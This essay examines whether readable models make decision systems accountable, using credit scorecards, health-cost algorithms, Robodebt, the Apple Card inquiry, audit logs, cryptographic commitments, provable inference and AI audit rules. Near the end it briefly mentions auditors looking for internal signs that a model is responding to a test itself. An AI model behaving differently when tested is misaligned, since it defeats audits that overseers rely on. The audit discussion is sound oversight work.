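The argument for readable models depends on two assumptions, and both fail in some ordinary cases. The first is that people who can follow a model will use what they read, for instance to notice when the model is wrong. The second is that reading the model shows how the whole system produces its decisions.

### Experiments on readable models

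*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online workers. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear formula. Some could see the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

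In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-input formula guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-input formula as a black box followed theirs, even though participants would on average have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

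The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra ones raised the price by $700,000. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the numbers were distracting people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who read it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

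The researchers had found the formula's weakness by reading it. The large weight on bathrooms showed them which apartments the model would get wrong, and they note that such cases would have been harder to find in a black box. Reading the formula therefore helped people studying the model but hindered those deciding a case. A lender could have its analysts read the scorecard before launch and its loan officers record their own view of each application before seeing the score, with a warning on unusual files. The participants were laypeople using a single formula, so loan officers might do better, but the lender should test this.

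*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) offers a design for such a test. Its researchers trained a bike-hire model with part of the data missing, then asked participants where it performed poorly. The correct answers were the input ranges where it differed most from a model trained on all the data.

Participants in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) classified birds with the help of a concept bottleneck model. In one of the two groups that could see the concepts, wrongly detected concepts made almost no difference to how often people chose the right answer. These participants either missed the errors or did not trust the model less because of them. No trial contained more than two such errors, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The concept names were also less clear than they looked. Two people who checked which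 concepts were really present initially agreed 90 per cent of the time for the birds, but only 74 per cent for phishing messages, where the concepts were more subjective.

People seem to make more use of concepts they can change. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople edited the concepts more often when the model was inaccurate. Experts made fewer edits over time, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had learned how the model behaved. But they also reported giving its predictions little weight, so understanding the model did not lead them to rely on it.

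### Long lists, many inputs and overlapping inputs

A clerk can easily trace one applicant through a list of 60 rules, but describing everyone the list refuses is far harder. A rule with two conditions can fail to apply in three ways, because either condition or both can be false. If each of the first ten rules has two conditions, the people who reach the eleventh may have failed to match the first ten in any of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and nobody can picture that group by reading the eleventh rule.

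When a scorecard has hundreds of inputs, the largest few losses can make up only a small part of the total. Suppose an applicant loses 20, 15, 12 and 10 points on four of 300 inputs and half a point on each of the other 296. The four largest losses add up to 57 points and the small ones to 148. If she missed the pass mark by 60 points and her refusal letter listed the four largest losses as the reasons, she could fix all four and still be three points short.

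Overlapping inputs can make even a short formula misleading. Suppose the lender counts late payments twice, once from its own files and once from a credit bureau's, and the two counts nearly always agree. Weights of −0.7 and 0 then give almost everyone the same score as weights of −1.7 and +1. A borrower with two late payments in both records loses 1.4 either way. But an analyst reading the second formula will see that late payments reported by the bureau improve the score, which does happen for the rare borrower whose late payment appears only in the bureau's records. The eight-input apartment formula similarly subtracted money for extra rooms to compensate for their overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought this might have confused people. A monotonic constraint on both late-payment counts would rule out the second formula.

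The evidence on how many inputs people can handle is mixed. In the first two apartment experiments, participants who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. However, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no sign that the number of inputs in an explanation affected how well people picked the more accurate of two models. Both results may be right, because picking the better model is a different task from working out what one model will do.

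### Predicting cost instead of illness

A reader who understands every weight in a model may still not know what the model is for. American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

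The software predicted what patients would cost, not how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* adds that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups. Testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

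A readable model could have had the same fault. Take an invented formula:

predicted cost = $2,000 + 0.8 × last year's cost

Suppose a hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. One patient cost $10,000 last year, so the formula predicts $10,000 and she gets the care. Another patient is just as ill but saw doctors less often and cost $7,000. The formula predicts $7,600 for him, so he doesn't get the care. Anyone can follow the arithmetic, and the formula may forecast spending very well. A thoughtful reader might ask why need is measured in dollars, but confirming the fault takes data on how ill the patients are, which the formula doesn't contain.

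The researchers then developed a corrected version. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, moving away from a target based only on cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that their evidence came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere.

Lenders also choose the target their model predicts. "Repaid" can mean that a borrower never fell 90 days behind, or that the lender eventually recovered its money. A card issuer that trained its model to predict profit would give a high score to a customer who reliably pays but is always late, because she brings in interest and fees.

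### Data, derived inputs and a vendor's score

A scorecard's weights do not show whether its input data are accurate or complete. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cites a federal study in which 5 per cent of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their cost of borrowing. It also says that payday lenders do not usually report loans that customers pay off, but unpaid ones often reach the credit file. A scorecard line for payday loans would therefore mostly reflect unpaid loans, however sensible its weight.

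Companies also calculate many inputs from other data. The invented lender's formula uses debt as a share of income, and lenders can define income in more than one way. American card issuers may count only what an applicant earns or include money she can reasonably expect to draw on, such as a spouse's pay. Suppose the applicant with a 45 per cent chance of repayment owes $12,000 and earns $30,000, which gives the ratio of 0.4. If her husband earns $70,000 and the lender counts it, the ratio falls to 0.12, *z* rises from −0.2 to 0.64, and her chance of repayment rises to 65 per cent. The lender would approve her without changing any of its five weights.

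An input can itself be the output of a black box. Lenders often combine their own scores with those they buy from companies such as FICO, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. Suppose a lender has a ten-line scorecard and approves anyone with 300 points. Nine lines use facts from the application and the credit file. The tenth uses a "stability score" from 0 to 100, which a data vendor calculates by a secret method:

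| Vendor's score | Points |
|---|---|
| 0–24 | 0 |
| 25–49 | 40 |
| 50–74 | 80 |
| 75–100 | 120 |

An applicant earns 240 points on the first nine lines. The vendor gives her a stability score of 38, worth 40 points, so her total is 280 and the lender refuses her. With a stability score of 50, she would have had 320 points and got the loan. If she lost no more than 20 points on any of the other lines, the main reason for her refusal is the 80 points she lost on the tenth line, the stability score. The lender can state this reason accurately but cannot explain it, and she cannot tell which fact about her to dispute.

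The vendor's score is only one of the ten lines, but it decides the outcome for every applicant with between 180 and 300 points on the first nine. Applicants with 300 or more pass whatever the vendor's score, and those with fewer than 180 fail. If 60 per cent of applicants fall in the middle range, a model that nobody at the lender has seen determines most of the lender's decisions.

An applicant's points on the tenth line can also change even if the lender doesn't change the scorecard. If the vendor revises its method and her stability score drops from 55 to 45, she loses 40 points. The vendor may use her postcode, which the lender had deliberately left out, or count late payments that she already loses points for on another line. The lender could demand the vendor's inputs, reasons and notice of changes. It could also refit the scorecard without the tenth line and work out how much money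 it would lose. If the loss is small, dropping the vendor's score is the simplest way to make the whole scorecard readable.

### Cut-offs, overrides and drift

Some systems have no fixed cut-off for anyone to read. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that programmes offering patients extra care have limited places. If a programme has 100 places and fills them in order of risk, the cut-off is the score of the hundredth patient. A patient with the same score in both months may get a place in March and miss one in April because more patients had higher scores in April.

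A system's decisions also depend on whether staff can overrule the model. In November 2025 the Australian government mandated a tool that uses data collected by human assessors to set older people's level of home-care funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened were placed on a lower level of support, and that the assessors could not override the result. The health department has received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has since passed a bill to ensure that people can override such tools, but the lower house had yet to approve it when iTnews reported in July 2026. An explanation of the tool's formula would not show families whether an assessor could correct its result.

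Drift is a change, after training, in the people a model scores or in how their data relate to the outcome. Suppose the invented lender's formula gives 1,000 borrowers a *z* of 0.5, which predicts that about 622 will repay. A recession then lowers everyone's true log-odds by 0.5, and only 500 repay. The weights haven't changed, so an analyst who reads them will find nothing wrong. The lender can detect the change only by comparing predictions with repayments, which may take a year or two to come in. It also sees repayments only from people it approved, so it won't learn that a group it refuses has become safer unless it lends to some of them.

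### Robodebt

The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of social security benefits. The scheme's central calculation was simple division. The software took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, often a whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.

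Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the next 13, truthfully declaring no income. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight over the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $100, the software calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $2,600. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $2,860. She owes nothing, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, notes that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

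In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He approved A$475 million in compensation in June 2026. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

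Several people read the rule and saw what was wrong with it. The royal commission into the scheme describes what happened in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service told the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Tribunal members cancelled debts for the same reason, but the department dealt with each case separately and otherwise ignored the rulings. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

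An outside examiner, acting ombudsman Richard Glenn, also read the rule and passed it. He reported on the scheme in April 2017 after studying its business rules. iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* quotes his conclusion that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department. That information was often a yearly total, which cannot show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. The software applied its rules correctly, so anyone who compared the two would find that they matched. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The ombudsman had seen the 2014 legal warning, but only after pressing for it, and the department responsible for social policy dismissed it with an explanation that the commission found to be untrue.

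The people who received the bills could not read the rule. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the first letters so that people would have to respond online.

The government had also changed which cases it applied the method to. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve large overpayments and contacting the person and sometimes the employer. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 mismatches with as little human involvement as possible. Officials assumed that the extra cases would contain debts too, although earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people in the automated scheme had received a debt calculated by averaging.

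Critics outside the government understood the fault in Robodebt within months, but the scheme ran for almost three more years because they could not stop it and the people with the power to do so defended it. The case is therefore weak evidence against readable rules, but much stronger evidence that making a rule readable does not ensure its faults are corrected.

### Apple Card

The Apple Card inquiry is nearly the reverse case. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that a "black box" algorithm had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not explain the difference.

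The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks in the state, ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. At the department's request, the bank also explained its decision on everyone who had complained to the department, and each time it could name the factors, such as income, debt, missed payments and credit score. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared often had quite different credit files. For example, only one might be named on the mortgage.

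None of this had reached the customers. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, and the bank at first made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. After the complaints spread, the bank reviewed two couples' files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days. No one could have predicted the new limits from a description of the model, because they came from the bank's review.

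The regulator called the bank's model complex but could still check it, mainly through its results. The test compared people with equivalent credit characteristics, which the regulator itself warned can reflect past discrimination. Such a comparison does not address that discrimination. One of the factors was a credit score, so some of the bank's explanations also rested on another company's formula.

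### Gaming and trade secrets

Companies have two main objections to publishing everything about such systems, one of which is that people could game them. Suppose the applicant with an estimated 45 per cent chance of repayment has only the four accounts on her file, and reads the lender's five weights. She opens two new accounts and keeps them in good standing. Her average account age falls from six years to four, which lowers her *z* by 0.2, but the extra accounts raise it by 0.4. Her *z* rises to 0 and her estimated chance to 50 per cent, enough for approval, although she is no more likely to repay. If thousands of people did this, the number of accounts would stop predicting repayment, so the lender would have caused drift by publishing its formula.

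The lender can fix this weakness by counting only accounts that are at least two years old. More generally, publication does little harm when the easiest way to improve a score is something the lender wants people to do. After the New York inquiry began, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for getting the card, such as paying on time and reducing their debts. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. An applicant who follows those instructions becomes a better risk. But some of the other advice on Apple's website, such as spacing out applications for credit, may improve a person's file without making her safer to lend to.

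Keeping a model secret also protects a lender less than it seems to. A broker who submits hundreds of applications can work out from the results what the lender rewards, while an honest applicant with one application can't. The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection. If a bank announced that it checked every transfer above $9,000, criminals could easily send $8,999 instead, so it makes sense to show the rule to an examiner but not to the public.

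The other objection is that a model is a trade secret. This is often weak for a lender's own scorecard, because the weights suit that lender's customers and a competitor would still need data on its own. The objection is stronger for the vendor of the stability score, because the formula is its product. But a company can let an examiner see trade secrets without publishing them, as Goldman Sachs did in New York and as EU law provides for disputes over credit scores. For government systems, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) went further and recommended making business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. It also recommended that departments say on their websites that they use automated decisions and explain in plain language how these work.

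Much of what organisations withhold, such as the fact that a computer made a decision, would give nothing away to a competitor and hardly help anyone cheat. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that Australia's information commissioner reviewed 23 government agencies with legal authority to use automated decision-making and found that only four disclosed using it. People who don't know that a computer made a decision have no reason to ask for the formula.

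## What an auditor needs and when it must be built in

People who ask how a computer decided their case depend on someone being able to find out. Being able to read a model is not always enough to audit it, contrary to the last premise of the argument for readable models. The hypothetical lender that published its five weights kept no record of versions, so nobody could confirm which formula it had used. An opaque model can still be audited if the company prepares for it, as another hypothetical lender did by keeping a full log of its unreadable network and letting an examiner test it freely.

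### The evidence and its deadlines

An auditor needs records, tests and access, and a company has to arrange most of these before it knows which decisions people will dispute.

| What the auditor uses | What she can check with it | When the company must arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's form, inputs and constraints | Whether the rule is sensible, and whether a property such as monotonicity holds for every applicant | Algorithm stage; a later change means training another model |
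| Written reasons for the design | What the company wanted to predict, and which alternatives it rejected | Algorithm stage, while people remember |
| Training data and settings | Whether the data were sound, and whether retraining gives the same model | Before launch |
| A frozen copy of each version, with its cut-off and software | Whether the model under examination is the one that made the decision | Before launch |
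| A log of decisions | What data the model received, what it returned and what staff did next | Before launch; nobody can log last year's decisions |
| Test access | How the model treats cases the auditor invents | Can come later if a frozen copy exists, though a buyer needs it in the contract |
| Independence | Whether anyone else should believe the findings | Can come later |

Choosing a readable model settles only the first row. In FICO's *Beyond Responsible AI*, the company's analytics chief, Scott Zoldi, notes that the record has to be built as the model is developed, even though "audit" sounds like something done afterwards. Logs also hold personal data that a company is not allowed to keep indefinitely, but the lender should keep them at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

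### A disputed refusal, with and without its records

Suppose the applicant with a 45 per cent chance of repayment complains in April about a refusal in March. She says one of her two late payments was her bank's mistake. The lender's log has this entry:

| Field | Entry for 12 March |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 7, with the file's fingerprint |
| Inputs as received | Accounts 6 years old; debts $12,000; income $30,000; 2 late payments; 4 accounts in good standing |
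| Output | *z* = −0.2, a 45 per cent chance |
| Cut-off | 50 per cent |
| Staff action | None |
| Reasons sent, in no order | Debt, late payments, too few good accounts |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that software computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The examiner computes the fingerprint of the archived version 7, and it matches. She enters the logged inputs, gets −0.2 again and confirms that this is below the cut-off. She then compares the inputs with the credit bureau's records and finds that on 30 March the bureau deleted one late payment as an error. The lender had applied its rule correctly to a wrong figure. With the correct figure, *z* is 0.5, the chance is 62 per cent and the applicant should have the loan.

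None of these steps required anyone to understand the model. The examiner could have taken the same steps with the two-million-weight network, but she could have judged the rule itself only with the formula.

Now suppose the lender kept everything except the inputs, and the bureau can supply only current figures. The examiner enters one late payment and debts of $12,000 and gets 0.5, an approval, although the log shows −0.2. Because the formula is readable, she can work out what might explain the gap. A second late payment would lower *z* by exactly 0.7, as would debts of $19,000 instead of $12,000, since 3 × 19,000 / 30,000 = 1.9 and 3 × 12,000 / 30,000 = 1.2. The refusal rested on an error if the cause was the late payment, but it was right on the day if the applicant owed $19,000 and has since paid off $7,000. The three reasons in the letter fit both explanations. The examiner can read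 the model but cannot settle the complaint, so the applicant will have to prove from her own papers what she owed in March.

Rerunning a decision is harder with a language model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary computer arithmetic depend on the software routine, how many requests the machine handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A scorecard rounds such differences away. In a language model, one of them can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token may then differ. A company that uses a language model to judge applicants therefore has to store the text the model produced, because it may never get the same text again.

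### FICO's ledger

FICO has built a system for keeping records of model development. In FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI*, Zoldi describes how banks used to work. A data scientist chose the inputs alone, built a model and left, and the company deleted the scientist's directories. No one could then say for certain which data or assumptions had gone into the model. Zoldi says in Global Finance's *Managing Internal AI Innovators* that banks told FICO 70 to 80 per cent of their models never reached production, partly because reviewers found such gaps too late.

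FICO calls its remedy "Auditable AI". The company has a single written standard for developing models, which includes a list of the learning algorithms its roughly 300 data scientists may use. Before work starts, a project's plan sets out the model's purpose, the data, the tests, the measure of success and who will do each task. One scientist builds the model, another checks the work and a third approves it. A ledger records each step, including mistakes and corrections, and FICO does not release a model until every requirement has an entry. If someone later finds a fault in one input, staff can search the ledger for every model that uses it.

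The ledger is a blockchain, in which each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(contents of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If a manager edits entry 40 to hide a failed test, the entry's fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy inside entry 41. Correcting entry 41 breaks the match with entry 42, so the manager would have to rewrite every later entry. A company that controls every copy of the ledger could do this, so the protection depends on how many outsiders hold a recent fingerprint. Emailing one to a regulator every week would provide much of the same protection without a blockchain.

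The list of permitted algorithms matters more for readability than the ledger. It gives somebody the power to reject a model before training, which few "no black box" promises include. FICO also decides during development what staff should monitor after launch. FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail* gives the example of two hidden units in one of its sparse networks that should both respond to about 1 per cent of cases in any hour. If the share falls below 0.5 per cent or rises above 1.2 per cent, the software alerts a person, who can switch to a simpler model.

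A ledger cannot prove that an entry was true when someone typed it. A checker who signs off without looking, for example, leaves the same record as one who looked. Zoldi reports fewer customer complaints and better models but gives no figures, and FICO holds a patent on the method. The ledger also covers how a model was developed, so a bank that buys the model still has to log its own decisions.

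### Sealed rules

A company can keep its rule secret and still let others check that it followed the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even someone who has read the rule may wonder whether it was used in her case or whether an official singled her out on a whim.

They call the missing assurance procedural regularity, meaning that the company settled its rule beforehand and applied the same one to everybody. One of the tools they propose for it is the cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The lender combines its model file with a long random key, computes the fingerprint of the two together and publishes it:

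commitment = hash(model, key)

Nobody can reconstruct the model from the commitment. If a court later orders the lender to hand over the model and the key, anyone can recompute the commitment and see whether the lender has swapped the model since. The lender can seal each applicant's data and result in the same way.

Opening the envelope gives the secret away, at least to the court. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the examiner that a calculation on sealed values came out as claimed, without showing her the values. One type of commitment makes the idea easy to see. It seals a number *x* with a random number *r* as

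C(*x*, *r*) = *g*ˣ × *h*ʳ

where *g* and *h* are public and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. Multiplying two seals adds the numbers inside, because *g*ˣ × *g*ʸ = *g*ˣ⁺ʸ. Take the ten-line scorecard on which an applicant earned 240 points from nine lines and 40 from a vendor's secret score. The lender publishes a seal for each number. The examiner multiplies the two, and the lender opens only the product. She learns that the total is 280, below the pass mark of 300, and nothing about how it divides. Full proof systems extend this to multiplication, comparison and looking up values in a table, so they can cover every step from the sealed data to the refusal. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, describes a protocol that combines commitments and such proofs into logs whose integrity the public can check.

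Kroll and colleagues also propose that companies prove general facts about their software. A short version of the proposal on a legal blog, *accountable algorithms* (2016), calls these facts invariants, meaning that they hold whatever the input. One example is Equifax's rule that no path in its network may have a negative product. Such a fact is far easier to prove if the company designed the software with the proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that tools available during design are much more powerful than those "bolted on" afterwards.

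Robodebt shows how little procedural regularity can guarantee. A proof that its software applied the rule consistently would have succeeded for every unlawful debt that averaging produced. The same kind of proof would have succeeded for the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. Kroll and colleagues concede that such a proof doesn't make the rule lawful or wise. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a reply to them, argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code.

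### What proofs cost today

Proofs are already practical for the models that lenders mostly use. The company Polyhedra (2025) reported proving one run of an image-recognition network with 15 million weights in about 2.2 seconds on a single processor core. A credit scorecard needs a tiny fraction of that arithmetic.

Proving that a language model produced a given reply was long impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that one of the better systems would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion weights. Proving times then fell quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on a 400-billion-weight model from Meta. It handles about 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary multi-core processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,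 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

Solberg's system, published the same month, proves a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion weights for 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times the cost of the request, but a lender using such a model to read 10,000 applicants' letters a year would pay only $640. It could pay less by proving only disputed decisions, provided it had sealed the model and the inputs when it made each decision. The proofs are more than 100 megabytes and would gradually leak secret weights, so Solberg recommends them for auditors and for models whose weights are public.

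A larger obstacle is that these proofs cover an integer version of the model instead of the original, because a proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg's integer version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies generated by the original model, none matched the integer model's first choice at every token. A company that wants to prove its answers must therefore serve the integer model to customers and accept some loss of quality. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which is much shorter than real conversations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

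Spot checks are cheaper and can cover the model that customers actually use. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, has the provider commit to all its intermediate results and then prove a random selection of them. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong, *k* checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ

Ten checks miss a fault affecting half the computation about once in a thousand times, but they miss a fault affecting a tenth of it 35 per cent of the time. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work on every reply without breaking the guarantee. Those settings are good enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model, which is the fraud Song mainly has in mind, but they would not catch one that altered a few words.

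All these methods establish which model produced an answer, but not why the model gave it. A proof can therefore make a system more auditable without making it more readable.

### Inspection and testing

An auditor can inspect a model by reading how it works, or test it by running cases and looking at the results. Danaé Metaxa, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist who co-wrote a book on AI audits, defines audits as testing alone. *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026) quotes Metaxa describing an audit as a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals".

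Testing can miss rare faults. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications produce no error, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3 / 3,000, or one in a thousand. A fault that affects one applicant in 100,000 has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in those tests, yet a lender with a million applications a year would make that mistake about ten times a year. An auditor who reads the weights of a monotonic network can rule out one kind of fault for every possible applicant, but can't tell from the weights whether a bureau supplied a wrong figure or whether borrowers' behaviour has changed since the lender trained the model.

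Some philosophers think good testing can replace understanding altogether. Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still use lithium without a settled account of its mechanism. Trials had shown that the drugs helped. London argues that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful proof that a system is accurate in a defined use serves patients better than an explanation that may be wrong. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, defend a related position, computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in trusting an opaque system if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence for this can come from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past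 successes and failures. They add that a reliable result does not by itself settle what a doctor should do.

Relying on trials works better for drugs than for credit models. A lithium tablet contains the same substance every year, but a supplier can change a model overnight, and the old trial then no longer applies. The pneumonia models are a harder case for London's argument because they were accurate on past patients, including asthmatics, but following their advice would have been dangerous. A trial on new patients might have exposed this, but some could have died first. Caruana and colleagues found the problem by looking at a graph. An average success rate also doesn't help a refused applicant who believes that her own figures were wrong.

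How much a tester can find also depends on access. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss too much. One reason is efficiency. With the weights, she can search for failures by the same method that trains a model, except that she holds the weights still and moves the input *x* towards a higher value of some measure of failure, *F*:

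*x* ← *x* + *η* × ∂*F*/∂*x*

Without the weights, an auditor has to guess. She also can't retrain a copy of the model to see whether a little more training would bring out a harmful ability, or look for internal signs that the model is responding to the test itself. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, training data and the developer's own test results. To protect secrets, they suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or use software that lets them run computations on the weights without copying them.

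The argument is strongest for language models, which can receive endless kinds of input. New York's regulator investigated the Apple Card with much less than full inspection, but it had the applicants' records and could demand explanations of individual decisions. A member of the public sending in test applications would have had neither the records nor that power.

### What regulators ask for

American bank supervisors relaxed their approach in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter on which banks had built their systems for checking models. The new guidance still recommends independent challenge, comparison of predictions with outcomes, an inventory of models and adequate documentation. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, it allows "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead.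 But the agencies wrote that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", which exempts the models that people find hardest to read. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical basis, which describes Robodebt's averaging. The lender's five-weight formula is still covered because a statistical method produced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used its bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to withdraw its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It also promised to ask banks for information about their use of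 AI, including the excluded kinds.

Canada, by contrast, makes no exception for generative systems. Guideline E-23, which its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027 for federally regulated banks and insurers. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, including those they have bought, rate the risk of each and scrutinize riskier ones more closely from design to retirement.

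The EU's AI Act makes some of this evidence compulsory for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before it puts a system on the market, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and signed and dated test reports. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a record of the algorithm stage. Article 12 requires that the system can log events automatically to help detect risks and monitor the system, but it does not require that a particular refusal can be rerun. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months, so the company may have lawfully deleted the relevant entry if a person complains after that.

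Providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance under the Act. Authorities can ask to see source code only if they need it and if tests and documents have proved insufficient.

New York City's experience with outside audits is discouraging. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The main figure in the audit is an impact ratio. If a tool passes 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women, the rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the ratio for women is 30 / 40 = 0.75. An auditor can calculate this from the tool's results alone, whether or not its workings are readable. The law sets no minimum ratio.

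In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers with neither had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such an employer is exempt or breaking the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

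Proposals for the companies that build the most capable models try to avoid this weakness by specifying access. Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's practice, in which outside testers get limited access for a limited time. The highest would give governments enough confidence to rely on the findings in a treaty. At any level, an auditor has to know that the model she tested is the one the company serves to the public. Checking this is one of the uses Anthropic suggests for FlashProve. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the page for a meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, discusses technical evidence that rival developers and governments could exchange to show that they had limited dangerous work. Such evidence would have to convince people who assume that the other side is cheating, so a developer's own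 logs would not be enough.
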